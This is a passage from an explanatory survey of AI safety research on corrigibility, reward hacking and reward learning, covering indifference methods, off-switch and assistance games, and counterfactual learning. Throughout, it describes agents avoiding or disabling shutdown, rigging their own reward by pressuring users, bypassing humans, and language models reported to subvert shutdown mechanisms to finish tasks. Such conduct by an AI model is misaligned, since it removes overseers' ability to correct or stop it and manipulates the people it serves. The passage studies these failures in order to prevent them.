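An agent that takes future changes into account can be useful when its reward function is sound and the danger comes from corrupted data. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used this idea to filter an agent's training data. The agent learns to predict rewards and future value. When it receives a reward that differs from its prediction, it makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies with its current estimates and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

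Their version of rocks and diamonds has a switch that makes each rock appear to be worth +10, although the user still wants only diamonds. An ordinary learner exploits the switch, while the filtered agent rejects the misleading data. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, the filtered agents ended up performing about as well on the true reward as agents trained on it. The method requires extra computation for every experience it checks. The main experiments also scored the two copies using the environment's true dynamics, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

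The filter also needs initial data that contains no exploits, so that the agent starts with roughly the right idea of its task. In the gridworld with the user, the agent starts with the wrong idea. A copy trained on the user's correction would collect fewer rocks and so score lower by the agent's current estimates, and a filter like this would probably discard the correction. Opryshko and colleagues prove that their method rejects sufficiently harmful updates and keeps sufficiently helpful ones, but both guarantees require the agent's estimates to be close to the true reward.

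### Paying the agent to accept a correction

Indifference methods let the agent foresee the correction but compensate it for the loss. Armstrong explains why the loss arises. Learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values, and these affect how willing it is to acquire new ones.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define a corrective reward that the agent receives once, just after its reward function changes:

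payment = V*(old reward function) − V(new reward function)

The first term is the most reward the agent could have expected from that point on if its reward function had stayed the same. The second is the reward it now expects under the new function.

Suppose the child holds R_B and expects a score of 10 from banking. A parent then says "doctor", which replaces R_B with R_D, under which the child expects a score of only 1. The child receives 10 − 1 = 9 as compensation, so its total is 1 + 9 = 10, the same as without the correction. If preventing the conversation lowered the child's score by even 0.1, the child would end up with 9.9 instead of 10.

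The compensatory reward can also be negative. If the child holds R_D and a parent changes it to R_B, the compensatory reward is 1 − 10 = −9. The total is again what the child expected before the change, so the child can't gain by persuading a parent to recommend the easier career.

The child can't alter the payment by what it does afterwards, so it then does its best as a doctor. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, in general, the agent acts optimally for the old reward function until the change and for the new one after it.

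In their own example, a robot hands out wristbands at a concert to show who is old enough to drink, and later serves at the bar. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. At the door, it loses 1 for asking to see a visitor's ID. A human checks its work 1% of the time, and it loses 1 if the check finds a mistake. Half of the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance correctly indicates their age two-thirds of the time.

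The robot averages about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone. The wristbands were supposed to show whom to serve, but the robot uses them to make more sales count.

A corrective reward between the two jobs cancels the reward the robot expects from the bar, so only the human checks affect its choice at the door. These checks lower its reward by an average of 1/300 per visitor if it judges visitors by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband. The robot therefore judges by appearance, and later serves whoever is wearing a wristband.

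The compensatory reward is fragile because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest adjusting the formula slightly to make it more stable.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines a similar compensating reward for an agent with a shutdown button. The paper proves that the agent won't give up even a little reward to change the probability that someone presses the button. Unfortunately, the agent also won't give up any reward to make sure that the button works.

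To see why, take the numbers from the example of the child and suppose that maintaining the means of correction reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent then expects 9.9 if it maintains them and 10 if it neglects them, with or without a correction. Neglect might make a later correction go so badly that the result is worth −100 under the new reward function, but the compensating reward would then rise to 10 − (−100) = 110, and the total would still be 10. The agent therefore neglects the maintenance to gain the extra 0.1. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for construction machinery and wouldn't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

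Their version of the compensatory reward also gives an agent an incentive to arrange its own shutdown in cases where it would otherwise get a low reward. For example, an agent that will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails expects 5. It can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The compensatory reward for a shutdown equals what the agent expects in the cases where the button isn't pressed, and once the arm is built, the coin lands heads in all of those cases. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected total from 5 to 10. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula avoids this particular problem because it uses the history up to the change. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent's expected reward under the old reward function is 0, so the compensatory reward brings the total to 0 as well.

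An agent may also have reason to stay away from the place where people can correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple compensating reward equal to the value the agent would expect once it had reached a shutdown button. If that value is 8 and a route that avoids the button is worth 9, the agent avoids the button, because the compensating reward doesn't cover what it loses by going near it.

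*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a scheme that gives the agent a slight preference for accepting updates. In one of its gridworlds, an agent heading for a target crosses a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse a request, the agent detours to the button. If the designer rewards shutdown, the agent goes back and forth to trigger requests.

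Hudson instead lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, then scores each action as though the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 to an agent that refuses requests, the detour is worth 9, and the bonus is 0.1. The direct route then scores 10.1 if the agent accepts and 10 if it refuses, while the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent goes directly to the target and accepts any request on the way. It maximises only the score of its present action, so it gains nothing by protecting its future goals.

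According to Hudson, this produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds, and a version that used only prompts made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. But designers still have to ensure that the agent loses at least a little reward by blocking updates, since the scheme doesn't otherwise discourage blocking. The agent also gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to ask for one.

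The largest drawback of this remedy for online reward learning is that the agent sees no value in learning more about the reward function. Waiting for a button press would raise the delivery robot's chance of being right from 60% to 88%. But if the robot ignores future changes in its estimate, it gives no credit for what the press might teach it, so any penalty for waiting, however small, makes it leave at once. Everitt and colleagues warn that programmers could build such an agent by accident. A natural design is to infer a best guess from the data so far and use it to score every simulated future, which leaves out what the agent would learn along the way.

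The gridworld with two parents shows both the benefit and the cost. A current-reward agent would start with an even mixture of R_B and R_D, under which the money is worth 5 and the stethoscope 0.5. It would go straight to the money in every set-up without asking anyone. Its true scores, with the mother's answer again treated as correct, would compare with the standard agent's as follows:

| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Current-reward agent |
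|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 4.9 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The current-reward agent no longer detours to hear a convenient answer or obeys whichever parent is closer. But when both parents would say "doctor", it still takes the money. It also does worse than the standard agent when the parents agree and either could tell it the right career. An agent sees value in asking them only if it plans for what it will learn, which it can do if it treats the true reward function as a fact it doesn't yet know.

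## Remedy: treating the true reward as a hidden fact

An agent that plans for what it will learn needs a goal that its plans can't change. Everitt and colleagues describe an approach called direct learning, in which that goal is the human's true reward function, θ* (theta star). The agent can neither observe θ* nor alter it, and treats what people say and do only as evidence about it. It chooses the policy π with the highest value of

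Σ_θ P(θ) × E[total reward under θ | π, θ]

P(θ) is the probability the agent currently assigns to θ being the true reward function. The second factor is the average reward the policy would earn if θ were the true reward function.

In the formal model, an agent could gain by shifting the weights on the reward functions. Under this remedy, the weights stay the same whatever the agent plans to do. A policy can score higher only by doing better under the candidate reward functions, for example by gathering evidence and then acting on it.

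For the delivery robot, which starts out 60% sure that the user wants "home", waiting for an ordinary button press is worth 0.88. Suppose the robot could first enlarge the "home" button so that the user presses it 90% of the time, whatever they want. If the robot's model of the user includes this effect, the robot learns nothing from the press, and the plan is worth 0.6. A direct learner therefore has a reason not to alter the buttons.

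The comparison agent in the gridworld with two parents treated the mother's answer as the hidden fact, so it fetched the stethoscope when both parents would say "doctor". The standard and current-reward agents took the money in the same case.

### Assistance games and the off switch

Assistance games apply direct learning to two players. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the prior over its values. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a designer having to reward teaching or learning separately.

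Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a one-round version to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. This is worth U to the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then allows it, for a reward of U, or switches the robot off, for a reward of 0.

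The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Suppose the delivery robot is about to leave a parcel at the office. Leaving it there is worth 1 if the user wants it there and −1 if not. If p is the robot's probability that the office is right, acting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the user always decides correctly, waiting for the user to decide is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

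Waiting is better than acting whenever p is below 1, and better than switching off whenever p is above 0, because the user vetoes the action only when its outcome would be bad. At p = 0.8, for example, waiting is worth 0.8 and acting only 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for any distribution over U, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the user is rational, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

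The result depends on the robot treating the user's decision about the switch as evidence about θ. If the robot assumed that the user would allow the action with a fixed probability q regardless of θ, waiting would be worth q × (2p − 1), which is never more than the better of acting and stopping. Uncertainty about θ gives the robot a positive reason to keep the switch working, whereas the compensating rewards described earlier made an agent indifferent to its off switch at best.

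#### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who follows the Boltzmann model. With β = 2, the user allows the delivery 88% of the time if the office is right and 12% of the time if it is wrong. Waiting is then worth

0.88p − 0.12(1 − p) = p − 0.12

This is more than 2p − 1 only if p is below 0.88, and more than 0 only if p is above 0.12. The robot waits for permission only while its confidence in the answer is lower than the user's reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, the toddler does not understand driving, and an off switch would make the journey more dangerous.

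This is awkward for online learning, because learning reduces uncertainty. After two presses of the "office" button, the robot's probability for the office has risen from 40% to 97%. Acting is now worth about 0.95 and waiting about 0.85, so the robot delivers the parcel without waiting for permission. That is the right choice if its model of the user is correct, but if the model is wrong, the robot has stopped waiting for permission when it most needs correction.

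*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game in which chance first decides what the human wants. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this analysis unrealistically assumes an irrational human minimises their own utility, and that its robot doesn't learn the human's preferences. In their version, the robot learns from preferences the human reports. They prove that when the human has bounded rationality, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's utility. A neural network that outputs a single best guess of the reward function doesn't meet this condition.

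### What the agent still wants from people

A direct learner can't gain by changing θ*, but it may still gain by changing what people say and do. Everitt and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that its only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make it more informative about θ*, provided that versions of the three assumptions behind current-reward planning hold for the data:

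- The data affects the world only through the agent's response to it. This fails if pressing the "home" button also unlocks the front door.
- The true reward function doesn't otherwise affect what happens in the world. This fails if a user who wants the parcel at home also drives there, because the robot might ask about the parcel in order to predict the traffic.
- Rewards don't depend on the data. This fails if the robot scores points for being thanked.

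Under these assumptions, data can affect the agent's reward only through the agent's later actions, and it can improve those actions only by giving the agent information.

Textbook IRL violates the first assumption because its data consists of actions, which can also change the world. A person who opens a door shows where they are going and also leaves the door open. A robot that wants the door open then has a reason, unrelated to learning, to influence the person. This may be harmless, since the robot still uses its beliefs about θ* to value the open door, but the guarantee no longer covers it.

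Even when the assumptions hold, an agent may cause harm to get better information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. Suppose the delivery robot could block the user's way until they answered carefully, raising β from 2 to 5. It would then be right 99% of the time instead of 88%, a gain of 0.11. If none of its candidate reward functions counts the user's distress, the robot will block the way. If it assigns a 50% chance that blocking the user lowers the true reward by 0.3, the expected loss of 0.15 exceeds the gain, and it will leave them alone.

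Direct learning thus protects the user from coercion only to the extent that the agent already believes the user might object to it. The designer has to build that belief into the prior, or the agent has to learn it before it can interrogate anyone.

### A wrong model of the person

To learn about θ*, the agent needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each thing a person might say or do under each candidate reward function. A mistake in this function can make the learning process riggable again.

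An agent wants to help a person into the right career, and gives "banker" and "doctor" a probability of 0.5 each. It can ask the person neutrally, or put so much pressure on them that they will say "banker" whatever they want. The agent correctly predicts the effect of the pressure. What it concludes from the answer depends on its likelihood function:

| Likelihood function | Chance of "banker" if the person wants banking | Chance of "banker" if the person wants medicine | Belief in banking after the answer |
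|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the answer as free, with β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Includes the pressure | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the free-answer function, the agent knows in advance that its belief will rise from 0.5 to 0.88, which violates conservation of expected evidence. Suppose that success in banking is worth 10 if the person wants banking, success in medicine is worth 1 if they want medicine, and the wrong career is worth nothing. If the agent scores each plan by the beliefs it expects to hold afterwards, it values applying pressure at 8.8 and asking a neutral question at only 5. The true expected reward is 5 for both plans, because the agent chooses banking either way, so the extra 3.8 is an error in its estimate.

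The agent in this example uses one model to predict the answer and another to interpret it. A consistent agent that believed all answers were free would expect "banker" only half the time, even under pressure, and so would see no benefit in applying pressure. But the inconsistency could easily arise in practice. An agent can learn to predict what people will say by observing them. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can't learn the likelihood function this way, because it never observes θ*, so the designer has to specify the function. Experience would then improve the agent's predictions of how people respond to pressure without correcting how it interprets their answers.

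#### Rationality and reward together

The designer could instead try to infer the person's biases along with their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued that this is impossible without further assumptions, because behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions. Someone who always walks to the office might want to be there and choose well, want to be anywhere else and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and walk there out of habit.

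All three explanations predict the same walk every morning, so watching for longer doesn't help distinguish them. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, since "wants the reverse and always chooses badly" is hardly more complicated than "wants it and always chooses well". People rule out the absurd explanations using assumptions about human nature that don't come from the behaviour.

Lazzati and Metelli show how conclusions about a demonstrator's reward function depend on assumptions about their behaviour, by listing the reward functions that fit a demonstration under several models of the demonstrator. Suppose a commuter's route scores 8 under the reward function "reach the office quickly", and the best route scores 10. This reward function is ruled out if we assume the commuter behaves optimally, but not if we assume people can fall short by up to 2.

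Benavoli and colleagues add that a person may have no preference for the robot to discover. If someone can't rank two options but has to pick one, they may pick differently on different days. The robot will interpret this as irrationality, although the problem is that the question forces a choice. They solve this by dropping the assumption that people can always rank two options.

### When disobedience is right

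Since a direct learner treats instructions as evidence, it can conclude that an instruction is mistaken. Everitt and colleagues, citing Milli and colleagues (2017), accept that ignoring an update causes no problem if the update is wrong. Suppose the user presses "office" twice and then "home". The third press lowers the robot's probability for the office from 97% to 83%, so the robot still goes to the office. If its model is accurate, this choice will be right 83% of the time, compared with 17% for obeying the latest press.

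Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* argues that this reasoning is too fragile to rely on for shutdown, because a programmer's mistake in the set of candidate reward functions can remove the incentive to obey. For example, suppose the user wants the parcel returned to the shop, which is not among the robot's candidates. The robot is 97% sure of the office when the user presses "stop". In its model, the user presses "stop" 12% of the time when the office is right and 88% when it is wrong, so its probability for the office again falls to 83%. If it can override the command, it will carry on. A second "stop" lowers the probability to 40%, and the robot takes the parcel to the user's home instead. However often the user presses the button, the robot can't conclude that the parcel should go to the shop, because its prior doesn't include that possibility.

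Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. This seems right for a robot that learns throughout its deployment. People are most likely to try to switch it off when something has gone wrong that the designers didn't anticipate, which is also when the robot's prior is least likely to include the true reward.

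#### Private information

A robot may also have reason to bypass a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reports a surprising result by Garber and colleagues (2025) that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait. This happens because the decision to wait itself conveys information.

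A small invented example shows how this happens. A robot has a parcel for a user's home, and knows whether it contains groceries or a surprise birthday present for the family. The user knows whether the family is at home. All four combinations are equally likely, cancelling is worth 0, and delivering is worth:

| Parcel | Family at home | Nobody at home |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 3 | −1 |
| Surprise present | −5 | 3 |

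The robot can ask "Deliver now?" but can't describe the contents. If it always asks, the user cancels when the family is at home, because delivery is then worth −1 on average, and agrees when nobody is home, because it is then worth 1. This averages 0.5. If the robot delivers groceries without asking and asks only about presents, a user who knows this policy knows that any question is about a present and will decide correctly. Groceries are then worth 1 on average and presents 1.5, so the robot's best policy bypasses the user half of the time and averages 1.25 overall.

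If the user didn't know whether the family was at home, the best average would be 0.5. The robot could reach it without bypassing anyone if it asked about groceries and cancelled presents on its own. The robot has a reason to bypass the user only because the user knows more. Communication is the better remedy in this case, since a robot that could name the contents and always asked would average 1.5.

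### Solving larger assistance games

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger one, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Both players gain 1 point for each block that either of them places or removes correctly, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

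A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts at building were mistakes. The AssistanceZero algorithm trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. Working with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or remove, from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%.

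Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

This is good evidence that an agent can maintain uncertainty about a complicated goal and treat corrections as information. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because an assistant that can only move around and handle blocks has few ways to influence a person. Laidlaw and colleagues do warn that in one variation on the standard algorithm, where the assistant was rewarded only for its own blocks, it might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

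The project also compared models of people. One model, trained by reinforcement learning to approximate Boltzmann rationality, finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. It was also much worse at predicting people's individual actions than models trained to imitate them. The Boltzmann formula therefore describes people poorly even when they are placing blocks and nobody is pressuring them. The final assistant learned with a simulated person that combined imitation with planning, based on 18 building sessions by five people.

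*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human knows the current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

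Two of the conditions are hard to meet. The human has to follow a prescribed algorithm that uses all past preferences to work out good joint policies, and the assistant has to observe the true reward after every round. A deployed assistant would more often see a rating or thanks, and an assistant that learned from such feedback could gain by influencing it.

### A person with no way to object

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot using ordinary IRL can leave a person with no way to correct it, even though both want the same result. In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

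The robot interprets the person's move as though the person were building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape always places a block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape does so half of the time. If b is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the probability rises only to one third. The robot still expects the tall shape, so it places its own block on top. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot rules out the wide shape and places its block at the side. Either way, the result is the tall shape. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational person. The problem arises whenever b is below one third.

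Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly for what they communicate. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, which removes all doubt, than at the side, where the robot might misunderstand. The robot can therefore take a block at the side as a signal for the wide shape. In the limit of a perfectly rational person, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one move, whatever its prior. The method finds an optimal solution in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward, and it can check whether a game meets these conditions.

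The robot now depends on the person knowing the convention. Suppose people really want the wide shape 20% of the time, but choose their moves as though they were alone. The original robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The new robot misreads half of the people who want the tall shape, so it is right only 60% of the time. If people signal, the new robot is always right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their approach makes a robot more responsive even if its model of the person is inaccurate, and a person who discovers the convention can get either shape. But this responsiveness requires a stronger assumption about how people behave.

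### Deference without uncertainty

Nayebi avoids relying on the robot's uncertainty by building deference into its goals. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five separate scores, in descending order of weight:

1. deference, which gives 1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding actions that close off future options;
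5. doing the task.

The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower-weighted scores can't outweigh deference. Suppose they are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. Waiting instead of acting gains 16 points for deference. Acting could gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points from truthfulness, caution and the task, so the agent waits. The delivery robot that was 97% sure of the office would also wait. Nayebi proves that this holds in a single round whatever the human and the robot know, and however irrational the human is, so the proof also covers the case that Garber and colleagues identified.

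Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models subverted the mechanism more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, whose instructions are supposed to take precedence over others.

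Deferring to an unreliable human can be harmful, and Nayebi's car would defer even to the toddler. He proves that an agent can be open to correction and still do more harm than good. His guarantee of a net benefit requires a human who switches the agent off whenever that would be better. The truthfulness score also allows manipulation, because it measures only whether each statement is true. A chatbot that leaves out the drawbacks of a risky plan, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did, could still get the maximum score. Developers would also have to train a real system to compute the five scores, and Nayebi acknowledges that mistakes in this training remain a problem.

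### Assumptions about fixed preferences

Treating the true reward as a hidden fact requires there to be a fact that stays put while the agent looks for it. The proposals differ in how much they require:

| Work | What it assumes about preferences |
|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | They stay the same throughout the game |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The value of the action is settled before the robot moves |
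| Laidlaw and colleagues | The person has one plan for each house and keeps to it |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | The person has one goal, from a known set |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | They can change every round, but nothing the players do affects the changes |
| Nayebi | Deference doesn't depend on them, but the task score is a fixed function of the state of the world |

The user who pressed "office" twice and then "home" may have changed their mind. A robot that assumes a fixed preference has to treat the third press as a mistake, and it drives to the office, 83% confident that the user wants to go there. The more evidence it has of the old preference, the longer it will take to detect the change.

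Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow for changes of this kind, but prove that their guarantee can't extend to preferences that change in the worst possible way in response to the players. In one of their games, the assistant has to name the human's current preference, but the human has one signal fewer than there are preferences. With ten preferences and nine signals, the best fixed pair of policies is right in at least 90% of rounds. An adversary who picks each new preference after studying the players' past behaviour can hold the players to 50% or below, which is less than 63% of what the best pair achieves. More practice doesn't close the gap. Real people's preferences don't shift to defeat an assistant, so the loss in practice could be much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't cover cases where the assistant's own behaviour affects what people want.

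## Remedy: learning what the human would have said without the agent's influence

A direct learner tries to find out what a person wants. Nobody can observe wants, so the designer has to specify how they give rise to words and actions. The designer could instead have the agent learn what the person would have said if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. The agent can't change this fact either, and it is closer to the evidence because it concerns ordinary events, such as button presses and answers to questions, whose causes an agent can study.

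### Three instructions about an envelope

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with three instructions for a new agent. Each refers to a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope:

- Maximise the reward function that was in the envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope an hour from now.
- Maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on.

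The first instruction gives the agent an uninfluenceable learning process, if the agent follows it. The agent can burn the paper, but this only destroys evidence of what was there an hour ago. The second instruction is riggable because the agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. It can do the same under the third instruction, but it learns nothing from its own message about what people would have written, so this process is also uninfluenceable.

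Suppose that the envelope will contain R_B, worth 10 to the agent, or R_D, worth 1, and that people are equally likely to choose either. If the agent leaves the envelope alone, its expected reward is 5.5 under the second and third instructions. If it writes R_B, its expected reward rises to 10 under the second but stays at 5.5 under the third, minus the penalty for writing. The third instruction also gives people another hour to decide, which the first does not.

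Armstrong described an earlier version in *Simplified explanation of stratification*, a forum post about an AI that will read its goal from a piece of paper. The AI considers each goal that the paper might have named if the AI had done nothing. It scores its plan by each of these goals and weights each score by the probability of that goal.

Stratification also protects against a trick in which the AI buys a lottery ticket and resolves to write "banker" on the paper if the ticket wins and "doctor" if it loses. If the AI then calculated the value of banking by assuming that "banker" was written on the paper, it would also be assuming that it had won the lottery. Under stratification, the odds of winning stay the same, because the ticket has no bearing on what people would have written.

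### Turning a default policy into a fact

Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process ρ into an uninfluenceable one:

1. Choose a default policy π, a fixed way of acting that nobody has optimised for reward.
2. For each environment the agent might be in, work out which histories the default policy would produce, and with what probabilities.
3. Apply ρ to each of these histories and average the resulting probabilities of the reward functions.
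4. Treat the result as a fact about that environment. The agent uses its real history only to work out which environment it is in.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the result meets the definition of an uninfluenceable process, however riggable ρ was.

In the parent example, each default policy leads to a different set of facts:

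| Default policy | Both say "banker" | Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Mother "doctor", father "banker" | Both say "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | R_B | R_B | R_D | R_D |
| Ask the father | R_B | R_D | R_B | R_D |
| Flip a coin to choose a parent | R_B | Half each | Half each | R_D |
| Ask nobody | Half each | Half each | Half each | Half each |

Armstrong and colleagues used the first of these in their gridworld. Their default policy moves east three times, which takes the agent to the mother and then into the wall. Under this policy, the correct career is whatever the mother would say, which is the rule the comparison agent followed in the earlier results.

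The agent doesn't have to carry out the default policy, which is why the comparison agent could fetch the stethoscope without visiting the mother.

The same construction fixes the AI that investigates two guards and can avoid an unwelcome answer by walking away. *Learning and manipulating learning* suggests using the answer the truthful guard would have given if the AI had asked immediately. Walking away doesn't change that answer. In the chess example, if the default policy is to leave the reward functions alone, the agent always tries to win with the side it is playing.

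### Estimating what would have happened

Everitt and colleagues, who trace the idea partly to Armstrong and O'Rourke, represent it with a twin-network diagram. This is a causal influence diagram with two copies of most of its parts. One copy shows what happens under the agent's real policy, and the other shows what would have happened under the default policy. The agent maximises

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ̃_t)

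where S_t is the real state of the world at time t, and Θ̃_t is the reward function that the system would have held at that time under the default policy. The agent thus earns its reward in the real world but takes its goal from the hypothetical one.

The two copies start from the same state and contain the same person with the same intended reward function, so the person's actions in the real world are evidence about what they would have done in the other copy.

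The delivery robot that can enlarge its "home" button has a default policy of leaving the buttons alone and waiting. Its goal is therefore to deliver to whichever place the user would have chosen with ordinary buttons. A direct learner enlarges the button, but this robot has a reason not to, because leaving the buttons alone lets it observe that choice.

With β = 2, as before, the robot will still go to the wrong place 12% of the time, because its goal is to follow the press the user would have made, even when that press is a mistake.

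To estimate the hypothetical press, the agent needs to know what causes people's feedback. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent can learn these causes and that they work the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds. A robot can learn how people use ordinary buttons by watching them, and it can check its predictions, whereas a direct learner can't check its likelihood function this way.

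Stability may be harder to achieve. After months with the enlarged button, a user may press that part of the screen out of habit. Restoring the old layout wouldn't show what they would have pressed without the habit.

Everitt and colleagues' pseudocode also reintroduces some of the assumptions they hoped to avoid. It takes a prior over intended reward functions and a model of how the person would update the system under each one, both of which direct learning also uses. They mention that a version based on structural causal models is possible. Even in the version they give, a mistake about what the person wants does no harm if the model still predicts the person's updates correctly, because the agent's goal depends on the updates.

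The calculation takes a lot of computation. For every plan it considers, the agent has to predict the real future, infer the hidden causes of the feedback, and simulate the default policy from the beginning of the run. It should then repeat all this many times and average the results.

Under the same three assumptions as current-reward planning, the only instrumental reason the agent could have to influence its implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. Like a direct learner, it might still get that information by unpleasant means.

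The gridworld results provide little evidence about whether an agent could estimate such hypotheticals in practice, because the comparison agent never had to learn what causes human feedback. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues still considered it an important next step to develop practical, scalable algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

### An algebraic correction

In an appendix, Armstrong and colleagues give another method, which adjusts the reward functions directly. It also starts from a default policy. For a run with a single turn, the correction for an action is

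T(action) = expected reward function under the default policy − expected reward function after the action

The designer adds T to whatever reward function the agent learns after taking that action. Every action then leads to the same expected reward function, so the process is unriggable. In longer runs, the designer repeats the correction at each turn.

Their example has two actions and two reward functions, R and R′. The first action always leads to R. The second produces one of two equally likely observations, one leading to R and the other to R′. They take the first action as the default. The last column below shows the same method's result when the second action is the default.

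| What happens | Original reward function | Corrected, first action as default | Corrected, second action as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | R | R | ½R + ½R′ |
| Second action, first observation | R | 3/2 R − ½R′ | R |
| Second action, second observation | R′ | ½R + ½R′ | R′ |

If the first action is the default, the expected reward function has to be R. The second action leads to ½R + ½R′ on average, so its correction is ½R − ½R′, which is half the step from R′ to R. Adding this correction to R′ gives the midpoint between the two. Adding it to R goes past R and gives 3/2 R − ½R′.

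Nobody proposed this reward function, and its negative weight could be dangerous. If R′ rewarded keeping parcels intact, the agent would have a reason to damage them.

The midpoint also causes problems. Suppose R rewards deliveries to the home, R′ rewards deliveries to the office, and the second action is asking the user. If the user says "office", the corrected robot values both destinations equally, even though the user has just told it where to go. If asking were the default, the robot would follow the user's answer when it asked, and its goal would be an even mixture of the two when it didn't.

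Even with a sensible default, the correction is weaker than the counterfactual construction. Swapping the reward functions before a game of chess leaves the expected reward function unchanged, so T is zero and the agent can still make the swap. In terms of Carey's comparison with medical treatments, the correction removes only the agent's average effect on the reward function, while the counterfactual construction removes its effect in every world.

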